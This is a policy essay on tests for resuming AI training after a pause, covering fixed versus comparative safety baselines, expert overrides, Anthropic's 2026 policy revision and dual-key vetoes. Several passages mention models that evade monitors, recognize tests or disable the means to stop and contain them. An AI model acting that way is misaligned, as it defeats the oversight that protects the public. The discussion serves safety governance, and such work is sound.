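The bail study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with its main findings unchanged. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that these tools have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even an accurate number may therefore have little effect if decision-makers are free to ignore it. Researchers know more about how well the tools predict than about how judges use them.

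The bail judges could override in both directions, whereas experts in the combined test can only refuse. Refusals reduce false resumption even if the experts have no skill, because they keep more systems paused, whether safe or unsafe. In the earlier example, the floor alone let 10 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones restart. If experts refused 30 percent of these at random, false resumption would fall to 7 percent and needless delay would rise to 37 percent. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe candidates, one in ten of the systems that restarted would be unsafe, with or without the experts. A low rate of false resumption is therefore poor evidence that a panel can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

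### Accountable to whom, and for what

A legal duty to give reasons makes a decision easier to review, but it may not make the decision better. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify themselves, and found that accountability can improve judgment, have no effect or make biases worse. It is most likely to help when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know, and when that audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

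People who must answer to an audience whose views they don't know tend to anticipate objections from several sides. If they know the audience's view, they often move toward it, which saves them working out their own. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. A panel that reports to a minister who has publicly promised a restart therefore has a poor audience, and so does one that reports only to campaigners for a permanent ban.

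*Do the Right Thing* tested how accountability affects professionals by putting advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This matters for resumption panels because their members may depend on AI companies or governments for access and future appointments, and will usually know what those bodies want.

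Lerner and Tetlock found that holding people accountable for how they decide tends to encourage a more even-handed look at the evidence, while holding them accountable for outcomes tends to make them defensive and more attached to a failing course. Experts accountable only for outcomes would also have a personal reason to refuse to resume training, because a disaster after a restart would be obvious, but nobody can observe the safe training that a refusal prevented.

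*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that favor process accountability but also points to blind spots in that research. One danger of process accountability is that a panel could follow every step and still miss a problem, especially if the steps date from an earlier generation of models. Someone therefore has to judge the procedure by its outcomes, checking later whether it catches unsafe systems.

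### The Space Shuttle's return to flight

NASA's decisions after the loss of the shuttle Columbia resemble a resumption test more closely than hiring or bail decisions do. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam insulation from the external fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before flying again. Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator at the time, said the agency would carry them out to the letter, according to a June 2005 Spaceflight Now article.

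An independent panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. The other three concerned stopping the tank from shedding debris, making the shuttle better able to withstand impacts, and inspecting and repairing its heat shield in orbit. The group said these were so challenging that NASA could not completely comply, and wrote that the failure "should not imply that the Space Shuttle is unsafe". According to Astronomy's *Panel* (2005), the group saw little safety benefit in delaying the launch until September.

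The task group could only advise, and SpaceNews reported that the decision was up to Michael Griffin, who had succeeded O'Keefe. Engineers had been unable to precisely describe the danger from ice shaking loose from the tank, but senior managers accepted the risk.

Discovery launched on July 26, 2005. A piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off the tank and missed the shuttle. The crew returned safely, but NASA suspended flights again for almost a year. The foam came from a ramp on the tank that NASA had considered removing before the flight but decided to keep.

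NASA had in effect waived a condition, and the hazard that condition addressed recurred on the next flight. Waiting to meet the condition in full would probably have grounded the shuttle for good, because tanks went on shedding some foam until the program ended in 2011. The more serious criticism concerns what NASA relied on instead. Flight International reported that the task group's final report found a lack of rigor in the engineering analysis of foam loss, and that members complained of managers who arrogantly dismissed ideas out of hand. Whoever waives a condition that is impossible to meet needs a better analysis of the remaining danger than NASA had.

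In June 2006, before the next flight, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recorded their positions as "no-go". NASA had removed the ramp that shed the large piece of foam in 2005, but the two men were worried about foam on the smaller ramps that keep ice off the tank's brackets. NASA rated this hazard "probable" and "catastrophic", meaning that the foam could well destroy a shuttle over the remaining life of the program.

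Griffin overruled them and publicly explained why before the launch. He argued that foam damage would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could inspect the heat shield and, if necessary, wait at the International Space Station for rescue. He was therefore risking the vehicle more than the crew. He also wanted to avoid a rush later, because NASA had to finish building the station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor kept their no-go positions but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew would have a refuge. Discovery launched on July 4, 2006, and returned safely.

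Griffin had overruled an expert determination, which the combined test does not allow. The procedure still had merits that the 2005 decision lacked. The objectors put their positions on record, it was clear who had made the decision, and critics could examine his reasons before anyone knew the flight's outcome.

The safe landing is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. Suppose an observer had thought it equally likely that the chance of losing the shuttle was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. A flight would end safely 99 percent of the time in the first case and 90 percent in the second, so after one safe flight the observer should be about 52 percent confident in the first case. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take 31 safe flights in a row. The flight also did not test Griffin's main argument, because the crew never needed to shelter at the station.

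Safe flights had misled NASA about the danger of foam loss. Shuttles flew 87 times without a loss between the Challenger disaster in 1986 and Columbia's last flight. Foam had come off the tank on most of the flights for which investigators had pictures. Each safe return made foam loss look more like a maintenance problem and less like a threat to the crew.

### From thousands of cases to a handful

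Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably estimate how well each judge performed. A resumption panel will have only a few cases and no comparable panels to measure it against, so nobody will be able to tell from its record whether its members resemble the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm.

Practice cases could supply some of the missing feedback. Before judging a real application, experts could assess a mix of models, some with faults planted by someone else and some without faults. If they approve the faulty models as often as the others, their judgment adds nothing to the numerical floor in detecting faults of that kind. The bail results suggest that this test would be a better way to choose experts than seniority.

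Designers built the hiring and bail scores from records of how earlier workers and defendants had turned out, so a person who overruled a score was going against a proven predictor. No AI safety floor has this advantage yet, because nobody has a record of catastrophic and harmless training runs to build one from. We therefore can't use the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm to estimate how often AI experts would be wrong to refuse. The experts would also have weeks to gather evidence, whereas the bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes.

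The tendency to see too many exceptions probably carries over to decisions about ending an AI pause, because it appears among clinicians, hiring managers and judges, whose work otherwise has little in common. AI developers have shown signs of it too. When the Anthropic reviewers dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, they were explaining away a bad result, as experts do when they grant a waiver without good grounds.

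Griffin's argument for flying would be harder to make for an AI training run, because it depended on a refuge the crew could reach after the damage had happened. The nearest equivalent is being able to stop the run and contain the model before it does serious harm, but a model that has learned to evade its monitors could disable that protection or hide the need for it. A developer who asks for a waiver on these grounds would need to show that the fallback works against the failure the floor is meant to detect.

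## Measuring safety against a fixed level or against a comparison

The space shuttle's design requirements ruled out shedding any debris that could endanger it. Before the loss of Columbia, however, NASA managers classed foam strikes as "in family", judging each one against earlier strikes instead of against those requirements.

The design requirement was an absolute baseline, a fixed level of risk or performance that does not depend on what others do. The earlier strikes served as a relative baseline, which is set by comparison with something else, such as an earlier model, a human or a competitor. In a resumption test, "at most one violation in 10,000 actions" would be an absolute baseline, and "fewer violations than the model that prompted the pause" would be a relative one.

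An absolute baseline stays the same as the industry changes. It also suits what the public has at stake, because a person harmed by an AI system is no better off if a rival's system was worse. But it is hard to find out whether a system meets the baseline.

A comparison can work even when nobody knows the true risk. Suppose a monitor catches 60 percent of violations. An old model commits 10 violations per 1,000 actions and a new one commits 5, so the monitor records 6 and 3. Both counts are too low, but they correctly show that the new model commits half as many. Under a fixed limit of 8 violations per 1,000 actions, the old model would have wrongly passed. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new model is better at evading the monitor. If the new model also commits 10 violations but the monitor catches only 3, it will wrongly appear twice as safe as the old one.

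### Four things to compare with

The last model before the pause is the easiest one to compare against, because the developer still has it and can run it and the new model on the same tests. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it reported that its new safeguards caught "considerably more" than before. But if the earlier model was the reason for the pause, a modest improvement on it proves little. The comparison also leaves out how much harm each failure can do, and a more capable model that breaks its limits equally often may do more damage each time.

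A competent human is a natural comparison for work that people already do. If a hospital accepts a certain rate of dosing errors from its pharmacists, it would need a good reason to reject a system that makes half as many. One such reason is that copies of a model share their flaws. If each of 1,000 pharmacists has a 1 percent chance of misreading a certain rare prescription, about ten of them will misread it. If a model has a 1 percent chance of having the same blind spot, its 1,000 copies will probably all read the prescription correctly. The average number of errors is still ten, but the worst case is far worse because all the copies could misread it together. For the most worrying capabilities, such as breaking into thousands of networks at once, there is no human record to compare with.

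A developer can also compare its system with those of the rest of the industry. Marginal risk is how much one developer's system changes the danger, given the systems others have built. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers measure it from different starting points, including human performance, which makes their results hard to compare. The best argument for using the rest of the industry as the baseline is that withholding a system may protect nobody if customers can get the same capability elsewhere.

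Comparing a world where the pause ends with one where it continues is closest to the actual decision. This comparison includes the medical research that a longer pause would delay, the safety research it would allow, and the advantage that developers outside the pause might gain. Nobody can observe both futures, so Finke's proposed council would have to forecast them. The comparison therefore requires expert judgment and can't supply a numerical floor.

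A developer can also compare a new model with the AI available at a fixed date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does this in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains that "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without the date, each new model would be compared with a world that already had its predecessors, and none might ever seem to add much.

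### How risk grows under a comparison

If a regulator lets each generation of models be up to 10 percent riskier than the one before, the risk after seven generations could be 1.1⁷, or 1.95, times the original level. Limits on testing could produce this result even if no regulator would openly choose it. If the older model fails in 1 percent of trials, testers need about 160,000 trials of each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent increase. A regulator that accepts "no detectable difference" from a smaller test allows increases at least that large. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last one approved.

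Comparing every generation with the same early model removes this kind of drift. The seventh generation could then be at most 10 percent riskier than the first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did something similar when deciding which models needed a full assessment. One ground was a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model, so two successive doublings were enough. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, it could have kept doubling compute without ever reaching the fourfold threshold.

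Risk can also grow while the measured failure rate falls. If a model performs 1 million autonomous actions a day and commits a violation in 1 of every 1,000, it commits 1,000 violations a day. If its successor fails half as often but people give it ten times as much to do, it commits 5,000 a day.

A fixed limit on the rate would not prevent this, since both models would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. The absolute baseline has to cap the total number of violations. The developer would then need to stay below 1,000 violations a day as use grew, and someone would have to keep counting them after the restart. For a training run, the total depends on how many copies of the model act at once and for how long. The developer can state both in its application, and an inspector can check them.

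### The ancestors of a failed hip

The US Food and Drug Administration has used a relative baseline for medical devices since 1976. For many devices, a manufacturer only has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as a predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to devices from before 1976. Until then, federal law did not require most makers to prove that a device was safe and effective before selling it.

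The agency cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, in 2005 without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ASR XL's predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. A manufacturer could also cite different predicates for different features, so the agency could clear a new combination of features that no one had tested as a whole.

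The FDA clears about 3,000 medical devices a year by comparing them with earlier devices, and most never face a serious recall, so one faulty hip implant is not enough to condemn the process. But in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that clearance by comparison could not establish that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process. The FDA kept it, but since 2019 has let makers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing test results with those of an earlier device.

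From 2000, NICE, the advisory body for England's health service, used a fixed standard for artificial hips, under which no more than 10 percent should need replacing within ten years. It lowered the limit to 5 percent in 2014 because most hips were doing much better than the old standard required. The ASR XL hip exceeded even the 10 percent limit within five years, but doctors learned this only because thousands of patients already had one. A fixed limit can reveal a failure that a chain of comparisons hides, but it can't provide the evidence needed to detect that failure in advance.

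### Two standards for European railways

The European railway standard EN 50126, first published in 1999, describes both kinds of baseline. Under a principle from France, a new system must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one. Under a principle from Germany, a technical system may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to a person's yearly risk of death. German engineers derived this figure from the lowest natural death rate, that of children aged 5 to 15, which they put at 2 in 10,000 a year. They allowed each technical system to add up to 5 percent of that rate, assuming that people encounter many such systems. The standard offers the two principles as alternatives.

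Because the French principle compares overall safety, a railway can make up for worse brakes with better signals, much as it could under a weighted score. The German limit caps each person's risk but not the total number of deaths, so a system with a million regular passengers could meet it and still kill ten a year. The standard partly deals with this by tightening the limit for systems in which one accident could kill more than 100 people.

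Under EU rules from 2013, railway engineers may judge a new system against an existing one only if the existing system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. US medical device law lacks this safeguard. It excludes a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it, but not if its maker stopped selling it. Under the railway rule, DePuy could not have relied on hips that surgeons had abandoned. Nor could an AI developer rely on the model that prompted a pause, because nobody would approve that model in the same form.

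### When everyone's marginal risk is small

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for some dangers but not others. Suppose five companies each offer a model that would help an attacker equally well, and none of the models has effective safeguards. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the attacker would get no such help if all five withdrew.

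Loss of control is different because each system adds its own chance of catastrophe. If five systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent. Removing one system lowers that chance to 3.9 percent, so the system's marginal risk is nearly as large as its absolute risk. A company therefore can't excuse a model that might escape its control by pointing out that a competitor's might escape too.

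Koessler and colleagues favor marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as developers express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether the starting point should include a company's own earlier models or models its competitors are expected to release. If it includes competitors' expected models, each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* credits Alaga and Chen with warning of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the starting point keeps rising and nobody notices that total risk has risen with it.

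### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to have an absolute but non-numerical baseline. It described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 2.2 of the policy also contained a simple test for resuming training after a pause. If a model in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, became as capable as one that required the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the standard and established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

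An exception in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), point out that the original 2023 exception was much narrower and covered only an "extreme emergency".

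On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Its main reason was a collective-action problem, in which each party has a reason to do what leaves everyone worse off. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

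Anthropic also said in the announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might be impossible for one company to put in place, since RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, out of reach for now.

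The collective-action argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. Whether that is true depends partly on how much the company speeds up its rivals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 report discusses several ways it does so: competitors train on Claude's outputs, research spreads, and Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. A full estimate of the company's marginal risk would have to include these effects as well as the danger from its own models.

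### Reporting the risk and approving the exception

Anthropic's current policy still requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies. In risk reports due every three to six months, the company assesses, for each listed threat, the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it.

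If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

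The approval rule makes the company's most tempting excuse harder to use, but Anthropic does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. By contrast, any one of the officer, the chief executive, the Board or the trust can decide that a report has been redacted too heavily. Without a similar rule for marginal risk, the decision probably falls to the officer, who interprets the policy and is one of the two people whose authority the approval rule limits.

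The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Matching or exceeding their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
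| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific | Only if it chooses to |

In a close race, the case that prompted the change, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The other commitments may seldom apply, because delay requires clear or strong evidence about rivals and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

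In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release its strongest internal model, but it was not slowing development broadly. The reporting duty worked, since the company published an unwelcome change. But the estimate is a word rather than a number, and no rule sets a level at which Anthropic has to stop.

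### Whether the new policy is better

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused when necessary, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and published more about its risks, which is the option they prefer. They also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force very expensive safeguards or a pause.

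They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a sacrifice that showed the danger was serious. A published report that the risk is unacceptable won't alarm governments as much. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Anthropic could also have made commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as employing a minimum number of safety staff.

Their most useful observation for a resumption test is that Anthropic changed the default. The old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors proved careless. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors prove careful or if it has a clear lead. This in effect shifts the burden of proof from lowering safeguards to raising them. When evidence about competitors is missing, as Anthropic says it often will be, the weaker safeguards now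 stay in place, where the old rule would have kept the stronger ones.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He writes that the old exception read like a provision for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for the broken promise. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replies that the company misjudged how favorable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments still matter because outsiders can verify more of them.

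Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, objects to binding commitments in general because a company knows too little in advance to choose them well. This is a fair criticism of a detailed list of safeguards for models that don't exist yet, but it is weaker against a limit on acceptable harm, which should depend less on how the technology develops.

Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic halted some training environments in the summer of 2026, but the halt was too brief and partial to show whether he was wrong.

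### Other companies' competitor clauses

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had competitor clauses before Anthropic's change. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

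These conditions are stricter than simply citing competition, but two of them are relative. If a rival has no safeguards, OpenAI can be "more protective" with very few. If attackers can already use the rival's system, loosening OpenAI's safeguards may add little to the overall risk, as with the five interchangeable models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, so the clause may also change.

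Google DeepMind's version is looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that the third version of the company's framework lets it justify deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors, without specifying how to weigh safety against innovation. The evaluation lowered the company's score for how well it defines the risk it will tolerate. Each of the three companies can therefore cite a competitor, including either of the other two, as grounds for accepting more risk.

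### When everyone has paused

A collective pause removes the main reason for judging a developer against its rivals. If every leading developer has stopped, a company can wait for better safeguards without letting a less careful one take the lead. In that case, Anthropic's argument supports measuring safety against a fixed level. The company would not follow its stricter standards alone, so it kept them as recommendations for the whole industry. It also writes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

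Marginal risk would also treat applicants unequally. The first developer to resume would be compared with a world in which nobody is training. If it received approval and later released a model that attackers could misuse, the next developer could argue that a similar model would add little risk. An absolute limit holds both to the same standard, but it must account for how many developers will resume. If society accepts a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and ten developers restart, each can add only about 1 in 100,000. The German railway rule divides a person's risk in much the same way.

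Even during a pause, a country outside the agreement may continue training, or a member may cheat. Models from before the pause also remain in use, so a new system that is no more capable may add little danger of misuse. Experts should weigh these factors when they compare resuming with a longer pause. But a developer shouldn't be able to meet the floor by citing them, because one member's cheating would then lower the standard for everyone else.

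*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal from December for developers to agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move as human capabilities grew and confidence in safety improved. Comparing systems with humans may be a workable way to decide when a check is due, but it doesn't establish how safe a system must be to pass. OpenAI has left open both the first threshold and how to pass it.

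### Requiring both

A resumption test could require a system both to meet a fixed limit and to do at least as well as the last model before the pause, so the stricter requirement determines whether it passes. Suppose the limit is 100 serious violations a day. If the earlier model had 1,000, a new system that halved that number would still fail. If the earlier model had 20, a new system with more than 20 would fail even if it stayed under 100.

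The two standards also guard against different mistakes. If testers set the fixed limit too loosely, or their monitor misses many violations, the comparison can still reveal that a new model is worse than the old one. The fixed limit prevents a new model from passing just because it matches an old model that was dangerous. Neither standard helps much against a model that recognizes tests or evades monitors better than its predecessor.

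Like any second requirement, the added standard causes more needless delay, though probably not much, since both results would come from largely the same tests. The delay grows if the model used for comparison keeps changing. A rule that each model must match the best one so far would keep getting stricter even after further improvement no longer mattered, and one lucky test result could set a standard that no later model meets. The comparison should therefore stay with one named model, and testers should decide in advance how large a difference counts as worse.

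A "whichever is stricter" rule also works only if both limits use the same unit. Testers can tell which of two limits on daily violations is stricter, but they can't rank a limit on the chance of catastrophe against a comparison of cheating rates. When the units differ, the system has to pass both tests.

Some fixed limits may be impossible to meet, as RAND's highest security level is now, and adding a comparison doesn't make them achievable. A company pausing alone would then face heavy pressure to rewrite the limit, as Anthropic did before it reached its own higher levels. In a collective pause, the developers would at least be waiting together, and a body that isn't trying to meet the limit could control it.

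## Tests that need the consent of two separate bodies

Whoever controls the limit could also hold a veto over the restart. In a dual key arrangement, two separate bodies must each consent before anyone can act. The name comes from nuclear weapons. When Britain hosted American Thor missiles around 1960, a British officer and an American officer each held a key, and neither could launch a missile alone.

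A test can combine a numerical floor with expert judgment without a dual key, which requires the consent of two separate bodies. One panel could check that a developer has reached the floor and then judge whether resuming is safe, but a government that controlled the panel would control both requirements. Two inspectors from different countries could form a dual key even if they applied one criterion to the same test results, because each could refuse. A dual key works only if neither body can overrule, replace or defund the other. The bodies must also judge independently, since a second approval adds little if it follows from the first.

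### Who holds the keys

A resumption test could require the consent of both a scientific body and a government or parliament. The scientific body's veto protects against politicians who want the economic benefits of a restart before the next election, and the political veto protects against experts who decide on everyone's behalf how much risk to accept. If the two bodies disagree, the pause continues, which suits developers outside the pause and anyone who opposes AI for reasons other than safety.

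The two bodies could instead be rival states. Each could then block a restart that would favor the other, or that the other has justified with false data. Because the existing limits stay in place unless both agree, a state that expects its rival to gain more from resuming has a reason to refuse even if training is safe. A state that is secretly breaking the limits gains the most from refusing.

A third possible pair, a developer and a regulator, provides only one check, because the developer applies only when it already wants to resume. Requiring the regulator's consent protects against commercial pressure, but a refusal benefits any competitors that have already resumed. The developer's own consent would be a safeguard only if someone inside the company, such as a safety committee, could refuse the chief executive. That committee might know of dangers that the regulator had missed.

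### Bosnia, 1993 to 1995

In June 1993, the UN Security Council authorized the use of air power to support peacekeepers in six "safe areas" in Bosnia. NATO had the aircraft, and in August its governing council agreed that strikes would also need the UN's consent. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, initially kept the decision on the first use of air power for himself. Early in 1994, he let his representative in the region, Yasushi Akashi, approve close air support, meaning attacks on forces that were firing at peacekeepers.

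The UN and NATO faced different risks. The UN had lightly armed peacekeepers spread across the country, many of them within reach of Bosnian Serb forces, and it wanted to stay impartial so that it could deliver aid. The United States pressed NATO for strikes but had no troops in the safe areas. Britain and France, also NATO members, supplied many of the peacekeepers and were more cautious.

The UN first requested close air support in March 1994, for French troops under fire near Bihac. Approval took so long that NATO's aircraft never attacked. In May 1995, NATO bombed an ammunition depot near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, and Serb forces took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage, as the UN had feared. UN commanders then became even more reluctant to approve strikes.

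Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica in July. Dutch peacekeepers asked for air support several times over five days. Their UN superiors rejected or delayed the early requests, so NATO had nothing to approve. General Bernard Janvier, the UN's military commander in the region, consented around midday on July 11. After two aircraft dropped bombs that afternoon, Serb forces threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers, and the Dutch government had further attacks called off. The town fell the same day, and over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

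The failure at Srebrenica was due mostly to the UN's own reluctance to use air power, though the dual key is often blamed. When the UN reported on the massacre in 1999, Kofi Annan, by then Secretary-General, accepted that the organization had been too unwilling to use it. The UN would have refused the same requests if it had held the only key, whereas NATO alone might have struck sooner, at greater risk to the hostages.

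After the massacre, the UN and NATO both kept their keys but changed who held them. In late July, Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN's key from Akashi, a civilian, to Janvier, and NATO delegated its key to its commanders. The UN also withdrew peacekeepers from exposed positions. On August 28, a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. General Rupert Smith, who held the UN's key while Janvier was away, agreed to strikes, and NATO's bombing campaign began on August 30.

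The new arrangement was faster partly because it was a weaker check. Two military commanders who had planned the operation together were less likely to disagree than a general and a diplomat. Removing the peacekeepers from danger was a better remedy than moving the key, because the danger to them was the UN's reason for refusing.

The dual key in Bosnia also shows that requiring two consents protects people only when doing nothing is safe. Requiring them to restart AI training makes sense if the pause itself does little harm, but requiring them to stop a dangerous training run would repeat the problem at Srebrenica, where delay helped the attackers.

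### A formula that whaling scientists agreed on

The International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. Changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep the moratorium in place indefinitely.

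The Commission's Scientific Committee spent years developing a formula for safe catches. The formula uses past catches and survey estimates of how many whales remain to estimate the stock's size (*P*), its size as a fraction of its level before whaling (*D*), and its productivity (*μ*). If *D* is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. Above that level, the limit is 3*μ*(*D* − 0.54)*P*. For a stock of 10,000 whales with *D* at 0.74 and *μ* at 0.02, whalers could take 120 a year.

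Because nobody knows *D*, *μ* or *P* exactly, the formula calculates the limit for many plausible combinations and picks a result somewhat below the middle. Poor surveys therefore tend to lower the limit. The scientists tested the procedure on simulated stocks over 100 years, including some where whalers had greatly understated their past catches.

At its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the formula, although the Scientific Committee had unanimously recommended it. Philip Hammond, the committee's British chair, resigned. His letter asked what the point of a scientific committee was if the Commission treated its advice on a matter of primary importance "with such contempt". The Commission accepted the formula in 1994 but kept the moratorium because it first wanted an agreed system of inspection and observation.

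Whaling countries such as Norway and Japan argued that the moratorium was supposed to be temporary. Governments had justified it on the grounds of scientific uncertainty, and scientists had now found a way to set limits despite that uncertainty. Some opponents replied that a formula can't protect whales from fleets that lie about their catches. They had a strong example, since Russian scientists began revealing in late 1993 that Soviet fleets had killed a vast number of whales and hidden it. Other opponents, including Australia, rejected commercial whaling no matter how many whales there were.

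Inspection was a legitimate reason for the Commission to wait, and one the whaling countries could have addressed, unlike an objection in principle to killing whales. Because the Commission could refuse on either ground, its members could negotiate over inspection for years without saying whether any system would satisfy them. The talks broke down in 2006.

The moratorium protected whales from countries that accepted it, but the deadlock drove whaling countries to hunt outside it. Norway had formally objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, using the scientists' formula to set its own quotas. It later lowered the formula's target population from 72 percent of the original stock to 60 percent, which allows larger catches. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. An AI agreement that never relaxed its limits could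 lose members the same way, and a departing member could keep the agreed test while loosening its numbers.

### Eight years at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Japan's Niigata prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear power plant by capacity. Its owner, TEPCO, also ran the Fukushima plant that melted down in 2011. All seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had shut down by March 2012. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority approved the safety design of Units 6 and 7 on December 27, 2017, but Governor Hideyo Hanazumi did not agree to a restart until November 21, 2025. The prefectural assembly backed him on December 22.

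The governor's veto rested on custom, because Japanese nuclear law doesn't require a prefecture's consent. Power companies seek it anyway under local safety agreements, and national governments have been unwilling to proceed without it.

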